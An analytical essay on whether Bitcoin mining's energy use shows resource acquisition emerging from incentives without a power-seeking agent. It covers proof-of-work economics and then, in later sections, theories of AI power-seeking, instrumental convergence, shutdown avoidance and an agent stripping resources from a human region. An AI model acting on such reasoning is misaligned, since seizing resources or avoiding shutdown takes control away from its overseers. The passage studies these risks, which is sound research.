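# Can resource acquisition emerge from incentives without a power-seeking agent?

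## What the question asks and how proof-of-work mining operates

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 with no bank or company in charge. Computers around the world keep its shared ledger of payments. Some of their owners, called miners, earn new coins by adding entries to the ledger, which takes electricity. In its *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that mining was using about 138 terawatt-hours a year in mid-2024, roughly 0.54% of the world's electricity. By December 2025 the Centre's preliminary estimate had risen to about 190 terawatt-hours, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026).

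Nobody chose that number. *Bitcoin*, the founding document published in 2008 under the pseudonym Satoshi Nakamoto, mentions electricity once and gives no amount. It compares Bitcoin to gold mining, in which miners spend resources to bring gold into circulation, and says that Bitcoin's resources are "CPU time and electricity". Aronoff (2024) points out in *Targeted Nakamoto* that Bitcoin's rules put no limit on the computing power miners apply, which can settle anywhere "from zero to unbounded".

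So Bitcoin mining came to use a large and growing amount of a physical resource, although no one had set this as a target. This bears on a common worry about advanced AI, that an agent will gather resources on a large scale because it wants them. Mining looks like a case of large-scale resource gathering without such an agent. How good a case it is depends on how mining operates and on what "without a power-seeking agent" means, since the phrase covers at least three different claims.

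### How miners make a block

Proof of work solves the problem of someone spending the same digital coin twice. A coin is a chain of signed records, and the recipient can check the signatures but can't tell whether the payer has already spent the coin elsewhere. A bank prevents this by tracking every account. Nakamoto wanted a system without a bank, so everyone had to see all the payments and agree on their order. If each internet address had one vote on that order, anyone who controlled many addresses could outvote the rest, so Nakamoto made voting require computation.

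A payer broadcasts a signed transaction. Nodes, the computers running the Bitcoin software, check that the signature is valid and the coins are unspent, then hold the transaction in a waiting area. A miner picks transactions from this area, usually those offering the highest fee for their size, and bundles them into a block with a special transaction that pays the miner. The software then builds an 80-byte summary of the block, called the header, which includes a fingerprint of all the block's transactions, a fingerprint of the previous block, and a number called the nonce that the miner can set freely.

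To solve the puzzle, the miner's machine runs the header through a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a number that looks random and that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. The block is valid only if that number is at or below a target. If the number is higher, the machine changes the nonce and tries again. With 256-bit hashes and a target *T*, each guess succeeds with a probability of about *T*/2²⁵⁶, so a valid block takes about 2²⁵⁶/*T* guesses on average. The Bitcoin developers' guide *Block Chain* gives a simple example in which the target is halfway up the range and half of all guesses succeed on average. At the target in force since 27 November 2026, a valid block takes about 6 × 10²³ guesses on average.

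Guessing takes no skill, and a machine that has failed a trillion times is no more likely to succeed on its next guess than one that has just been switched on. A miner who makes 1% of all the guesses will therefore find about 1% of the blocks in the long run, though the wait for any particular block varies widely. The average gap between blocks is about ten minutes, but EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) records one of more than 98 minutes on 26 November. Most miners even out their income by joining pools, which share rewards according to the guesses each member contributes.

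Checking a solution takes only one hash. When a miner finds a valid block and broadcasts it, other nodes verify it almost at once, and miners accept it by starting work on the next block, which includes the accepted block's hash. If the winning miner has paid itself more than the rules allow, honest nodes reject the block, however much work went into it. If two valid blocks appear together, miners may briefly work on different ones, until one branch has more work behind it and everyone follows that branch.

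Anyone who wants to rewrite an old payment therefore has to redo the work for that block and every block after it, while the honest miners keep adding more. The expense of doing this protects the network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calculated that gaining a majority of the network's computing power would take about 1.74 million current machines, at a cost of $11 billion, and 6.1 gigawatts to run them. It regards this as a simplified figure that understates the true cost. Nakamoto meant mining to be costly, so the electricity use is deliberate, but the design does not fix how costly mining should be.

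### What the rules fix

The miner who adds a block receives the block reward, made up of newly created coins (the subsidy) and the fees from the block's transactions. The subsidy is now 3.125 bitcoin. Fees added only 0.61% to the subsidy in the two weeks to 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

The subsidy follows a fixed schedule, starting at 50 bitcoin per block in 2009 and halving every 210,000 blocks, which takes almost exactly four years at ten minutes a block. It fell to 25 in 2012, 12.5 in 2016, 6.25 in 2020 and 3.125 in April 2024, and the next halving should come around April 2028. This schedule caps the supply at 210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 21 million coins.

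For that schedule to mean anything in calendar time, blocks have to arrive at a steady pace, and left alone they would not. If miners doubled their machines, they would find blocks twice as fast. The difficulty adjustment takes care of this. Difficulty is a measure of how low the target is, and so of how many guesses a block takes. After every 2,016 blocks, each node compares the time those blocks actually took with the two weeks (1,209,600 seconds) they ought to have taken:

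new difficulty = old difficulty × 1,209,600 / actual time in seconds

A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. Every node calculates the new difficulty from the same public timestamps, so they all get the same answer and nobody has to announce it.

The rule moved the difficulty in both directions in November 2026. Over the 2,016 blocks that ended on 14 November, a block took 11 minutes and 1 second on average, and the difficulty dropped by 9.13%. Over the next 2,016, the average was 9 minutes and 18 seconds, and on 27 November the difficulty rose by 7.61%. BTC Mining Markets calculates that this increase cut the expected subsidy for a machine making a quadrillion guesses per second (one petahash) from 0.00046627 to 0.00043328 bitcoin a day.

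The second figure comes from simple arithmetic. At the target pace, miners find 144 blocks a day, which at 3.125 bitcoin each makes 450 new coins. At the new difficulty, keeping that pace takes a network hash rate, the total number of guesses per second, of about 1,038,600 petahashes. Dividing 450 by 1,038,600 gives 0.000433. At the target pace, the number of coins miners share does not depend on how much computing they do. If they all doubled their machines tomorrow, they would get extra coins for about a week, until the next 2,016 blocks were done. After that they would use twice the electricity, on the same type of machine, for the same 450 coins a day.

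Electricity is not part of these rules. The adjustment calculates difficulty from timestamps, and it works the same way whether the guesses come from ten efficient machines or a thousand wasteful ones. In the *Methodology* for its electricity index, the Cambridge Centre explains that the network's actual power demand is impossible to determine because the network is decentralised, so it estimates demand by assuming that miners are "rational economic agents" who run only profitable hardware.

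The total is the number of guesses multiplied by the energy per guess. In mid-2024 the network was making about 557 quintillion guesses per second, and the firms in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey reported an average of 28.2 joules per trillion guesses. Their product is 15.7 gigawatts, which over a year gives the 138 terawatt-hours. The number of guesses results from thousands of separate decisions to buy a machine, plug it in or switch it off. The energy per guess depends on what chip makers sell and how quickly miners replace old equipment.

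### Agents, power and convergence

Here, a goal-directed agent means a system that selects its actions for their expected effect on some outcome. People do this, and so do firms, at least roughly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly describes artificial agents as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. A system that reaches a stable result without selecting actions for it, such as a river flowing to the sea, is not a goal-directed agent.

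Power-seeking is an agent's pursuit of resources, options or control because these help with many later goals. A firm that buys a transformer to run next month's machines has acquired a resource for one job. If it buys the same transformer because it expects grid capacity to be worth having whatever happens to Bitcoin, that is much closer to power-seeking, though the two purchases look the same from the outside. Tarsney also applies the term to things other than physical resources, including information, self-preservation and improvements to the agent's own thinking.

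Instrumental convergence is the thesis that links the two ideas. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, states it briefly as the claim that a wide range of ends have common means. Resource acquisition is a standard example, since an agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess can both use more computers. If the thesis is right, one can predict something about what a capable agent will pursue without knowing its ultimate goal. Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis establishes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its leading defences fail to support a version strong enough for the argument that AI poses an existential risk.

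### Using a resource and accumulating one

"Resource acquisition" can mean accumulating resources or just consuming them, and the difference matters in mining. Mining machines turn the electricity they draw into heat almost immediately. Their work makes the ledger harder to rewrite, which benefits everyone who holds the currency, but nobody can reuse last year's electricity for something else.

Miners can also acquire things that last, unlike the electricity they use. Suppose two miners use the same amount of electricity in a year, but one rents space and sells every coin to pay the power bill, while the other owns the land and the grid connection and has kept some of the coins. At the end of the year, only the second has much that could serve another purpose. The machines hardly count, because the specialised chips are good for little besides Bitcoin's puzzle. Worries about power-seeking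 are mostly about holdings like the second miner's, and annual electricity use is a poor measure of those.

Such holdings exist, and some have already changed their use. In the first half of 2026, the publicly traded miners covered by TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2026) gave up an estimated 15% of their working hash rate, and much of the power went to computing for AI. AI and high-performance computing revenue rose by 52% from the first quarter to the second at the companies that reported it directly. But TheEnergyMag reports that only about 10% of the miners in the Cambridge Centre's newer survey had moved any power to such work. An AI data centre also needs better cooling, better networking and far more capital than a mining site. Still, investors have started to value mining companies for their land and grid access as well as their coins, as they would any asset with more than one possible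 use.

These assets belong to separate owners. The network owns no land and has no contract with any utility, and nobody can redirect all 190 terawatt-hours to another use.

### Three readings of "without a power-seeking agent"

Someone who says that mining gathered resources without a power-seeking agent could mean any of the following:

1. There were no goal-directed agents involved at all.
2. There were agents with goals, but none of them sought power.
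3. There were agents who may have sought gain or even power for themselves, but none of them aimed at the total.

Mining can't illustrate the first reading, because miners plan. Of the firms that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed, 60% named hedging their power costs as a key way of managing risk, and 55% named spreading their sites geographically. When asked in 2024 to forecast the network's hash rate at the end of the year, the firms gave a median of 750 quintillion guesses per second, and the actual figure was 796 quintillion. Something like mould spreading over bread would be a clean example of the first reading.

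The second reading is hard to check because it is a claim about motives. It fits the hobbyist of 2010 who left a home computer running overnight for a few coins fairly well, but it fits large firms less clearly. According to TheEnergyMag, miners who were considering a move into AI gave financial resilience and a stronger market position as their main reasons, and a stronger market position is at least related to power. Whether such ordinary commercial ambition counts as power-seeking depends partly on how the term is defined.

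The third reading is compatible with motives of that sort because it concerns only the total. It has some initial plausibility because miners split the pot, so each miner's share shrinks when somebody else adds a machine, which gives each a reason to want the others to stop. But the companies that make the machines sell more of them when the total grows, and people who hold bitcoin may welcome a higher hash rate because it makes an attack more expensive. Either group could want a larger total without being able to control it.

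The third reading, that nobody planned the total, does not imply the second, that nobody was after power, though the two are easy to confuse. Every miner could be after power and the total could still be unplanned. To infer the second reading from the third, one would need to show that miners who wanted only this month's income would have built up much the same demand.

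## Why mining uses as much energy as its rewards will pay for

At $60,000 a coin, the 450 new coins that miners share each day are worth $27 million. Under simple assumptions, miners will spend nearly that much trying to get them. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calls this result "widely known" and cites six earlier papers with some version of the same equation.

### A contest for a fixed prize

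Call the daily reward R, the hash rate of the whole network H, and the hash rate of one miner hᵢ. Let c be the cost of running one unit of hash rate for a day, counting both the electricity and a day's worth of the machine's purchase price. The miner's expected daily profit is

R·hᵢ/H − c·hᵢ

A miner who adds a machine gets a larger share of the reward. But the machine also raises the network's total hash rate, H, so once the difficulty has adjusted, every machine earns a little less, including the ones this miner already owns. With both effects included, one more unit of hash rate earns the miner R(H − hᵢ)/H². The miner keeps adding machines until that amount falls to the unit's cost, c.

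If n miners all face the same costs, they end up the same size, so hᵢ = H/n. Putting that into the condition gives R(n − 1)/(nH) = c, and multiplying both sides by H gives the total that miners spend:

cH = R(n − 1)/n

With a reward of $27 million a day, the formula works out as follows.

| Number of miners | Total spending per day | Profit per miner per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $13.5 million | $6.75 million |
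| 10 | $24.3 million | $270,000 |
| 100 | $26.73 million | $2,700 |
| 1,000 | $26.97 million | $27 |

Adding a machine reduces what every existing machine earns. Spending rises with the number of miners because the miner who adds the machine bears less of that loss. If two miners each own half the network, half of the loss falls on the one who caused it. With a thousand equal miners, almost all of it falls on the others. Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, call this a competitive externality and point out that miners would gain by taking it into account if they could act together.

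Miners would find it hard to keep such a deal. Suppose two miners agree to switch off half their machines. Once the difficulty has come down, they collect the same coins for half the money, and each one's profit rises from 25% of the reward to 37.5%. But if one of them then raises its spending from 12.5% of the reward to about 23%, its profit rises to about 42%, at the other's expense. The other has the same incentive, and if both keep responding to each other, they end up back at their original spending.

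Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly*, prove these results and note that their model is formally identical to one that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Tullock studied rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to win something valuable, such as a monopoly licence, instead of producing something new. In his contest, as in mining, the biggest spender is the most likely to win but isn't certain to. Economists call it rent dissipation when the competitors together spend most or all of what the prize is worth.

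The analysis so far holds the number of miners fixed, but in Bitcoin anyone who can buy a machine and download the software can start mining. Under this free entry, people keep joining until a newcomer can expect no more than an ordinary return on the money invested. At that point total cost equals total reward, cH = R, which is the limit of the formula above as n grows. Ma and colleagues conclude that, for a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources mining uses. They also calculate that cutting the block interval from ten minutes to five, with the same reward per block, would double the spending, because miners would be competing for twice as much each day.

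There is some evidence that the mining market behaves like this. If entry is free, the income from a unit of hash rate should have a ceiling, because miners will buy machines whenever income is high enough for a new one to pay for itself, and the added hash rate pushes income back down. In *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, Prat and Walter (2018) fitted only two numbers to the network's hash rate, this ceiling and the rate at which better technology lowers it, and then predicted the hash rate from the dollar value of the reward. The predictions were close from April 2011 to January 2013 and from October 2014 to March 2017. In the second period, they were close even when the two numbers were fitted only to the early months and used to predict the rest. Prat and Walter excluded the twenty months in between, when miners were switching to specialised chips and technology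 was improving much faster than the model allows. The model was also less accurate around the July 2016 halving, because it assumes that miners don't anticipate halvings.

### From dollars to kilowatt-hours

To turn spending into energy one needs to know how much of it goes on electricity and what electricity costs. If miners spend the whole reward, then

E = s·R/p

where E is yearly energy use, R is now the yearly reward in dollars, s is electricity's share of total cost and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour.

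Miners earn 164,250 new coins a year, worth $9.86 billion at $60,000 each. Transaction fees currently add less than 1%, so this estimate excludes them. If miners spend 60% of that income on electricity (s = 0.6) at $0.05 a kilowatt-hour (p = $0.05), they spend $5.91 billion and use about 118 terawatt-hours a year. At $100,000 a coin, they use about 197 terawatt-hours.

These inputs are illustrative, though the electricity price is fairly well supported. Cambridge's electricity index also uses five cents, according to the American power research institute EPRI (2025). Firms surveyed by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported a median of 4.5 cents for electricity alone and 5.55 cents all-in.

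The share s is much less certain. The same survey found that electricity made up over 80% of miners' cash operating costs, but those exclude buying machines. If machines account for a quarter of total cost, s is about 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. A J.P. Morgan estimate, reported in Blockspace's *Bitcoin miners spent an estimated $2.1 billion on energy in Q3 2025*, provides a rough check. Miners earn about 41,400 new coins in a 92-day quarter, so they spent roughly $51,000 on energy per coin. If each coin was worth $100,000, energy took about half of the reward. With s = 0.5 instead of 0.6, the second example gives 164 terawatt-hours instead of 197.

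Both examples give figures close to the Cambridge Centre's estimates of 138 terawatt-hours for mid-2024 and 190 for December 2025. This shows only that the formula gives the right order of magnitude, because a slightly different value of s would have changed either figure by tens of terawatt-hours.

The formula is more useful for showing what affects energy use. Energy use rises in proportion to the coin price, and it halves when the subsidy halves, unless the price doubles. If s stays the same, cheaper electricity doesn't save miners money in the long run, because they use more of it and their total bill stays the same.

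### Why better machines don't lower the total

The formula does not include the efficiency of the machines. Making twice as many guesses per kilowatt-hour would halve the electricity needed only if the total number of guesses stayed the same.

More efficient machines would reduce mining's energy use only if the number of guesses stayed the same. Suppose a new machine costs the same to buy and run as an old one but makes twice as many guesses. The first miners to get it earn twice as much per machine as everyone else, so others buy it too, and the network's hash rate goes up. Blocks then arrive too quickly and the difficulty rises, so each guess earns less. Miners stop buying only when a guess earns no more than it costs. By then the cost per guess, c, has halved, the hash rate, H, has doubled, and total spending, cH, again equals the reward, R. Most owners of old machines have switched them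 off, because they now earn half as much for the same electricity.

In most industries, more output eventually lowers the price because buyers have had enough of the product. Prat and Walter observe that in mining the difficulty adjustment has this effect instead, making income per unit of hash rate fall in inverse proportion to the total hash rate. The industry's revenue therefore stays the same however much it produces, and lower costs can only lead to more guesses.

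Bertucci, Bertucci and colleagues (2020), in *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining*, separate the ordinary hash rate from what they call the real hash rate, which is discounted for technological progress much as economists adjust prices for inflation. They prove that if the coin price is constant and technology improves steadily, the real hash rate settles at a fixed level. The ordinary hash rate keeps growing at the rate of technological progress, because miners have to keep buying machines just to offset the ageing of their old ones.

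Mining hardware became about 350,000 times as efficient between 2009 and 2024, while mining went from a negligible use of electricity to about half a percent of the world's. In the hardware history in *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (Lasi and Saul, 2020), an ordinary processor in 2009 made about 100,000 guesses per joule, and the specialised chips of late 2015 made about 10 billion. Cambridge found an average of 28.2 joules per trillion guesses in 2024, or more than 35 billion guesses per joule. TheEnergyMag reports that power use rose by 38% between Cambridge's two studies because the growth of the network outweighed continued gains in efficiency. These figures don't isolate the effect of efficiency, because the dollar value of the reward also changed over those years, and in the model changes in the reward drive total energy use.

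Energy use can fall if s falls. If more efficient machines are also much more expensive, miners still spend the whole reward, but more of it goes on hardware and less on electricity. Aronoff describes a proposal by Mirkin and colleagues to cause this shift deliberately by requiring a delay before each miner's block can join the chain. This would give miners a reason to spend more on equipment and less on running it, without changing their total spending.

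### What a single miner would do

When n = 1, the formula gives total spending of zero. A miner with no competitors gets the whole reward whatever its hash rate, so extra machines only add expense. In Arnosti and Weinberg's version, a lone miner could always do better by halving its computing power, so it never settles on an amount. Ma and colleagues add a minimum amount of computing power, because the puzzles must still be solved on time, but conclude that a monopolist could operate the network "on a laptop". The monopolist would have to cut its computing power in stages, because one adjustment can divide the difficulty by at most four. Once the difficulty had adjusted to each cut, the monopolist would earn as many coins per day as before.

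Bitcoin's first days show how little computing this takes. Lasi and Saul start their model at about 7 million guesses per second, an estimate of what Nakamoto had available in 2009. A processor of that time would have drawn about 70 watts to do this. At five cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $31 a year, while the yearly reward at $60,000 a coin is nearly $10 billion.

A single owner of all the mining machines who wanted the coins, as miners do, would need almost no electricity. Mining uses so much because nobody can hold the total down. Miners would all be better off if everyone cut back in proportion, which is a good reason to think that none of them aimed at the total. They are still goal-directed agents, and every step of the derivation relies on their choosing the more profitable option.

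The comparison leaves out security, though. If the network ran on one laptop, anyone with two could overtake it. Budish works out how much protection a given level of mining provides. An attack costs some multiple of what honest miners spend while it lasts, and under free entry they spend what the reward pays them. The reward therefore has to be large compared with what an attacker could steal, and if the sum at risk grew a thousandfold, the reward would have to as well. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) similarly argues that miners who switch off for part of the time save electricity but leave the network less protected.

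Some of the energy therefore provides trust that a lone miner would have to provide in another way. A lone miner could do this as a bank does, by having a reputation to lose and courts to answer to. Budish argues that this kind of trust is far cheaper because one police force or court can protect a great many transactions at once. Ma and colleagues add that a monopolist might have little reason to cheat, since cheating would put its own future income at risk. But people who use Bitcoin to avoid relying on a bank would not regard this as the same product, and Ma and colleagues say they have not modelled the benefits of decentralisation.

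It is also unclear how much of the present spending is needed for security. Miners can enter freely, so the amount they spend depends on the reward, whether or not that matches the risk. Budish notes that an attack might destroy the value of the attacker's own specialised machines, for instance by making the currency collapse, and calculates that this would make attacking a thousand to ten thousand times as expensive. If so, a much smaller network could be safe enough. He does not find this altogether reassuring, since the possibility of such a collapse is itself a serious weakness.

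Anyone earning $27 million a day from a laptop would soon attract competitors. In the model, a newcomer with one small machine earns R/H per unit of hash rate and stays away only if that is no more than c, which means that cH must be at least R. A lone miner who kept others out simply by running machines would therefore have to spend the entire reward, as competing miners would. It might do better by keeping spare machines ready and switching them on only when a rival appeared, which would tie up money in hardware but use little electricity. Or it might have a legal right to exclude others. The saving from having a single miner depends on some such means of exclusion. Ma and colleagues accordingly suggest that a network could cut its costs by limiting how many miners may compete at any one time.

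### How well the assumptions hold

Miners' costs differ, although the derivation assumed they were the same. Blockspace reports that the power cost per coin for several publicly traded miners in the third quarter of 2025 ranged from about $38,800 at Cipher to about $67,700 at MARA. When costs differ, free entry removes all profit only for the highest-cost miner that still finds it worth joining, and miners with lower costs keep some of theirs.

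In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, the most expensive miners have costs nearly twice those of the cheapest, and only the seven cheapest take part. Their solution implies that these seven spend about 72% of the reward in total, compared with 86% for seven miners with equal costs. Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021), in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, add that miners typically get cheap power under contracts that cap how much they can draw. When the reward rises, the most efficient miners can't expand to match, and costlier ones fill the gap. The hash rate therefore rises less than proportionally with the reward, a pattern they also find in Bitcoin's data. Scaling up from $60,000 a coin to $100,000, as in the example above, therefore probably gives too high a figure.

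The formula also simplifies by treating hardware as if miners rented it by the day. Miners actually buy machines that are useless for anything except mining, and once they have paid, the purchase price no longer affects whether they keep running them. Suppose a machine earns $100 a month when its owner buys it, and costs $60 a month in electricity plus $40 a month for the purchase price spread over its life. If the coin price drops by 30%, the machine earns $70. Nobody would buy one now, but anyone who already has one will leave it on, because $70 still covers the electricity. The formula gives a 30% fall in energy use, but owners won't switch off machines of this type until the price has fallen by more than 40%. Prat and Walter call this a range of inaction, in which income is too low to attract new miners but too high to drive out existing ones.

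Listed miners seem to have been in or near that range in late 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025), total expenses, including overheads and financing, exceeded revenue for most of the miners that one data provider tracked. Some operators had begun to scale back. But Cambridge's preliminary estimate of mining's electricity use for the same month was still about 190 terawatt-hours a year.

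The split between hardware and electricity may also change as halvings shrink the subsidy and miners come to depend on fees. Each new block clears out the best-paying transactions, so the reward available in the first minutes afterwards may not cover the electricity. Miners would then leave their machines idle until fees had built up again. Kılıç and Akar estimate that, with free entry, such gaps will first appear in 2044 or 2056 in most of their scenarios, and could last about two and a half minutes out of every ten by 2070. Miners would still have to recover the purchase price of the idle machines, so this would lower s.

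Entry is also slower than the model assumes. Lasi and Saul estimated how long the network takes to close the gap between its actual hash rate and the break-even rate. Their best fit was an adjustment time of 1,482 days until about mid-2019 and 264 days after that. Their model counts only electricity as a cost, which exaggerates how profitable mining was, and they describe the switch between two values as a quick fix. Still, the long delay is consistent with what buyers experienced. Capponi and colleagues mention that Bitmain, the leading manufacturer, doubled its prices and sold machines months before it could ship them. In Scimex's *Booming Bitcoin could 'lock in' huge energy use equivalent to London's emissions*, a Dutch researcher says the same about the boom of early 2021 and adds that, with so many machines already on order, even a fall in the coin price would probably not reduce energy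 use any time soon.

While such delays last, miners who already have machines make good profits, and total spending stays below the reward. Prat and Walter found that when the coin price jumped by 30% or more in a day, income per unit of hash rate rose above their ceiling for a while. It then came back down because the hash rate caught up, not because the price fell. In Bertucci and colleagues' model, miners keep less profit the easier machines are to get, and none if nothing stands in the way of getting them. It seems best to read R as the level that spending moves towards, sometimes over years, rising to it after the coin price rises and falling to it after the price falls.

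The hardest assumption to assess is that the coin price comes from outside the model. Pagnotta argues that the price and the network's security determine each other. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price*, Chen (2025) describes a loop in which a higher price attracts more mining, more mining makes an attack less likely, and a safer ledger makes people more willing to hold the coin, which raises the price again. Chen shows that the loop settles at a single price as long as a higher price deters buyers more than the added security attracts them. Otherwise there may be more than one stable outcome, and a loss of confidence could start a spiral in which falling price and falling hash rate reinforce each other.

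Chen proposes a theory and a way to test it, but reports no results from that test. Chen does cite other studies that have repeatedly found that changes in the price tend to come one to six weeks before changes in the hash rate, with no comparable effect in the other direction. This suggests that it is reasonable to take the price as given when explaining how mining follows the reward from month to month. Doing so is a much bigger assumption in the case of the lone miner, because it means that a ledger run by one owner on a laptop would still pay out coins worth $60,000 each. If buyers value Bitcoin partly because no single party controls it, the coins would be worth less and the lone miner would collect a smaller reward.

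## The view that resource acquisition comes from goal-directed agents

Bitcoin miners want money for different reasons, which may include saving for a house or supporting a church. They still buy the same machines, so an observer can predict the purchase without knowing what the money is for. Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the instrumental convergence thesis to extend this reasoning to agents whose goals are unknown.

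### From useful to pursued

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expects sufficiently advanced systems of any design to have certain "drives", including to protect themselves, keep their current goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. By a drive he means a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". It comes from the way a goal-seeking system chooses, so nobody has to build it in.

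The stock example is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It ranks actions by how many paperclips each is likely to produce. More electricity and more computers usually mean more paperclips, so an action that obtains them ranks higher than one that doesn't. The same reasoning applies to other goals. To counteract this tendency, a designer would have to make the system rank actions lower for taking resources.

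The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012. In the passage that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom calls a means convergent if having it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances, which implies that a great many intelligent agents will probably pursue it. His list of convergent means is close to Omohundro's, with better technology added. He combines this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so people can't count on an intelligent system to have a goal that makes resources unattractive. In his view, even a system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources".

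The word "implying" leaves out a step, because having a resource can help an agent even when trying to get it would not. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of achieving its goal with the computers it has, and more computers would raise that to 80%. If the attempt to get them works only half the time, and people shut the agent down when it fails, trying gives the agent a 40% chance of achieving its goal, so it does better not to try. It should try only if the attempt works more than 75% of the time.

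Gallow objects to this step in *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of *Instrumental Divergence*, though the draft's main argument doesn't depend on the objection. Being a billionaire would help Gallow do many things, but Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time it would take, even without the risk of failure. An AI whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk.

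Some people reply to Gallow that a superintelligent system could get resources at much lower cost than humans can. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only partly right, because the chance of failure is also a cost, and it depends on ability. If the agent in the example were good enough to succeed nine times in ten, trying would give it a 72% chance of achieving its goal, whatever the goal was.

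### Counting the goals that favour more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to formalize the argument mathematically. Their agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns a reward to each state and represents the agent's goal. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the largest total discounted reward. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

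They understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward an agent can earn starting from state s. R(s) is the reward in s, which the formula leaves out because the agent can no longer affect it. The average is over reward functions. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step, since the total would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

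Suppose an agent at a fork can go left into an end state or right to a junction that leads to three other end states. Once it enters an end state, it stays there for good. Every state has a reward drawn independently and at random between 0 and 1. On the left the agent has no choice of end state, so its reward averages 1/2. On the right it can choose the best of three, and the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 in the left-hand end state and 3/4 at the junction.

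If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the one-off reward at the junction hardly matters, and it heads for the best end state. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, and three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. (This matches the POWER figure only by coincidence. If rewards ranged from 0 to 10, POWER would be 7.5, but the probability would still be 3/4.) An agent that cared only about the next step would compare the left-hand end state with the junction, and go right half the time. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal account of the theory, Turner works through a similar case in which two of three end states are reached through a state called "wait". For two-thirds of goals, patient agents choose to wait.

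The result doesn't depend on drawing the rewards at random. Suppose the left-hand end state gives a reward of 10 and the other three give 1, 2 and 3, so that going left is best. There are 24 ways to distribute these rewards among the four end states. The 10 is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. The same split holds for the largest of any four different rewards.

This is a small instance of the symmetry argument that Turner and colleagues use. Suppose the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, with some states relabelled. Then swapping the rewards of the matching states turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements of any given set of rewards favour right as favour left. This is what "most" means in the theorem.

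Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. If shutdown is a single state that an agent can never leave, and there are many other places it could end up, then an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown under most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, staying alive is optimal for most ways of assigning rewards to what is on the screen, including ways unrelated to the usual score.

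They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents who care a great deal about the future "tend to seek power by accumulating resources" at the expense of other agents. They also give an example in which the action with more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals. They caution that real AI systems are rarely optimal and seldom observe their whole environment.

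Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument beyond optimal agents to decision procedures that range from optimal to random. They found that many of these are retargetable, meaning roughly that changing a setting redirects them towards different outcomes, and that retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power. A loose kind of goal-directedness may therefore be enough to produce power-seeking. Turner has since become more sceptical of the original work. In a note added to the informal account in 2023, Turner stands by its narrow technical claims but calls it "practically irrelevant to alignment" (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

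### A model with resources in it

The states in Turner's model have no parts, so the model contains no electricity, money or land for an agent to take. John Wentworth made this point in a review posted under the informal account. He suggested starting instead from the idea that distant events often depend on only a few things nearby. In a strategy video game, for example, players can eventually build or destroy almost anything, and a handful of resource counts limits them in the long run. Agents that want to affect the distant future will therefore compete for the few things it depends on.

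An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), does include resources. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes their toy universe as a set of regions filled with bits. The agent gains a unit of energy each time it permanently spoils a 1, and can use a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but values them more in some regions than in others. Suppose a 1 is worth one point in the region where humans live and three points elsewhere. Each time the agent spoils a 1 in the human region and uses the energy to make one elsewhere, it gains two points. It therefore keeps going until there are no 1s left to spoil in the human region or no 0s left to turn elsewhere.

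Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because everyone already knew that an agent with little concern for people would treat them badly, and if the designers gave the human region the greater weight, the agent would bring resources into it instead of taking them out. This objection has some force against the claim that AI threatens humanity. It matters less for whether goal-directed agents gather resources, because an agent with almost any unequal weights will strip one region to supply another.

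### Disputes over the count

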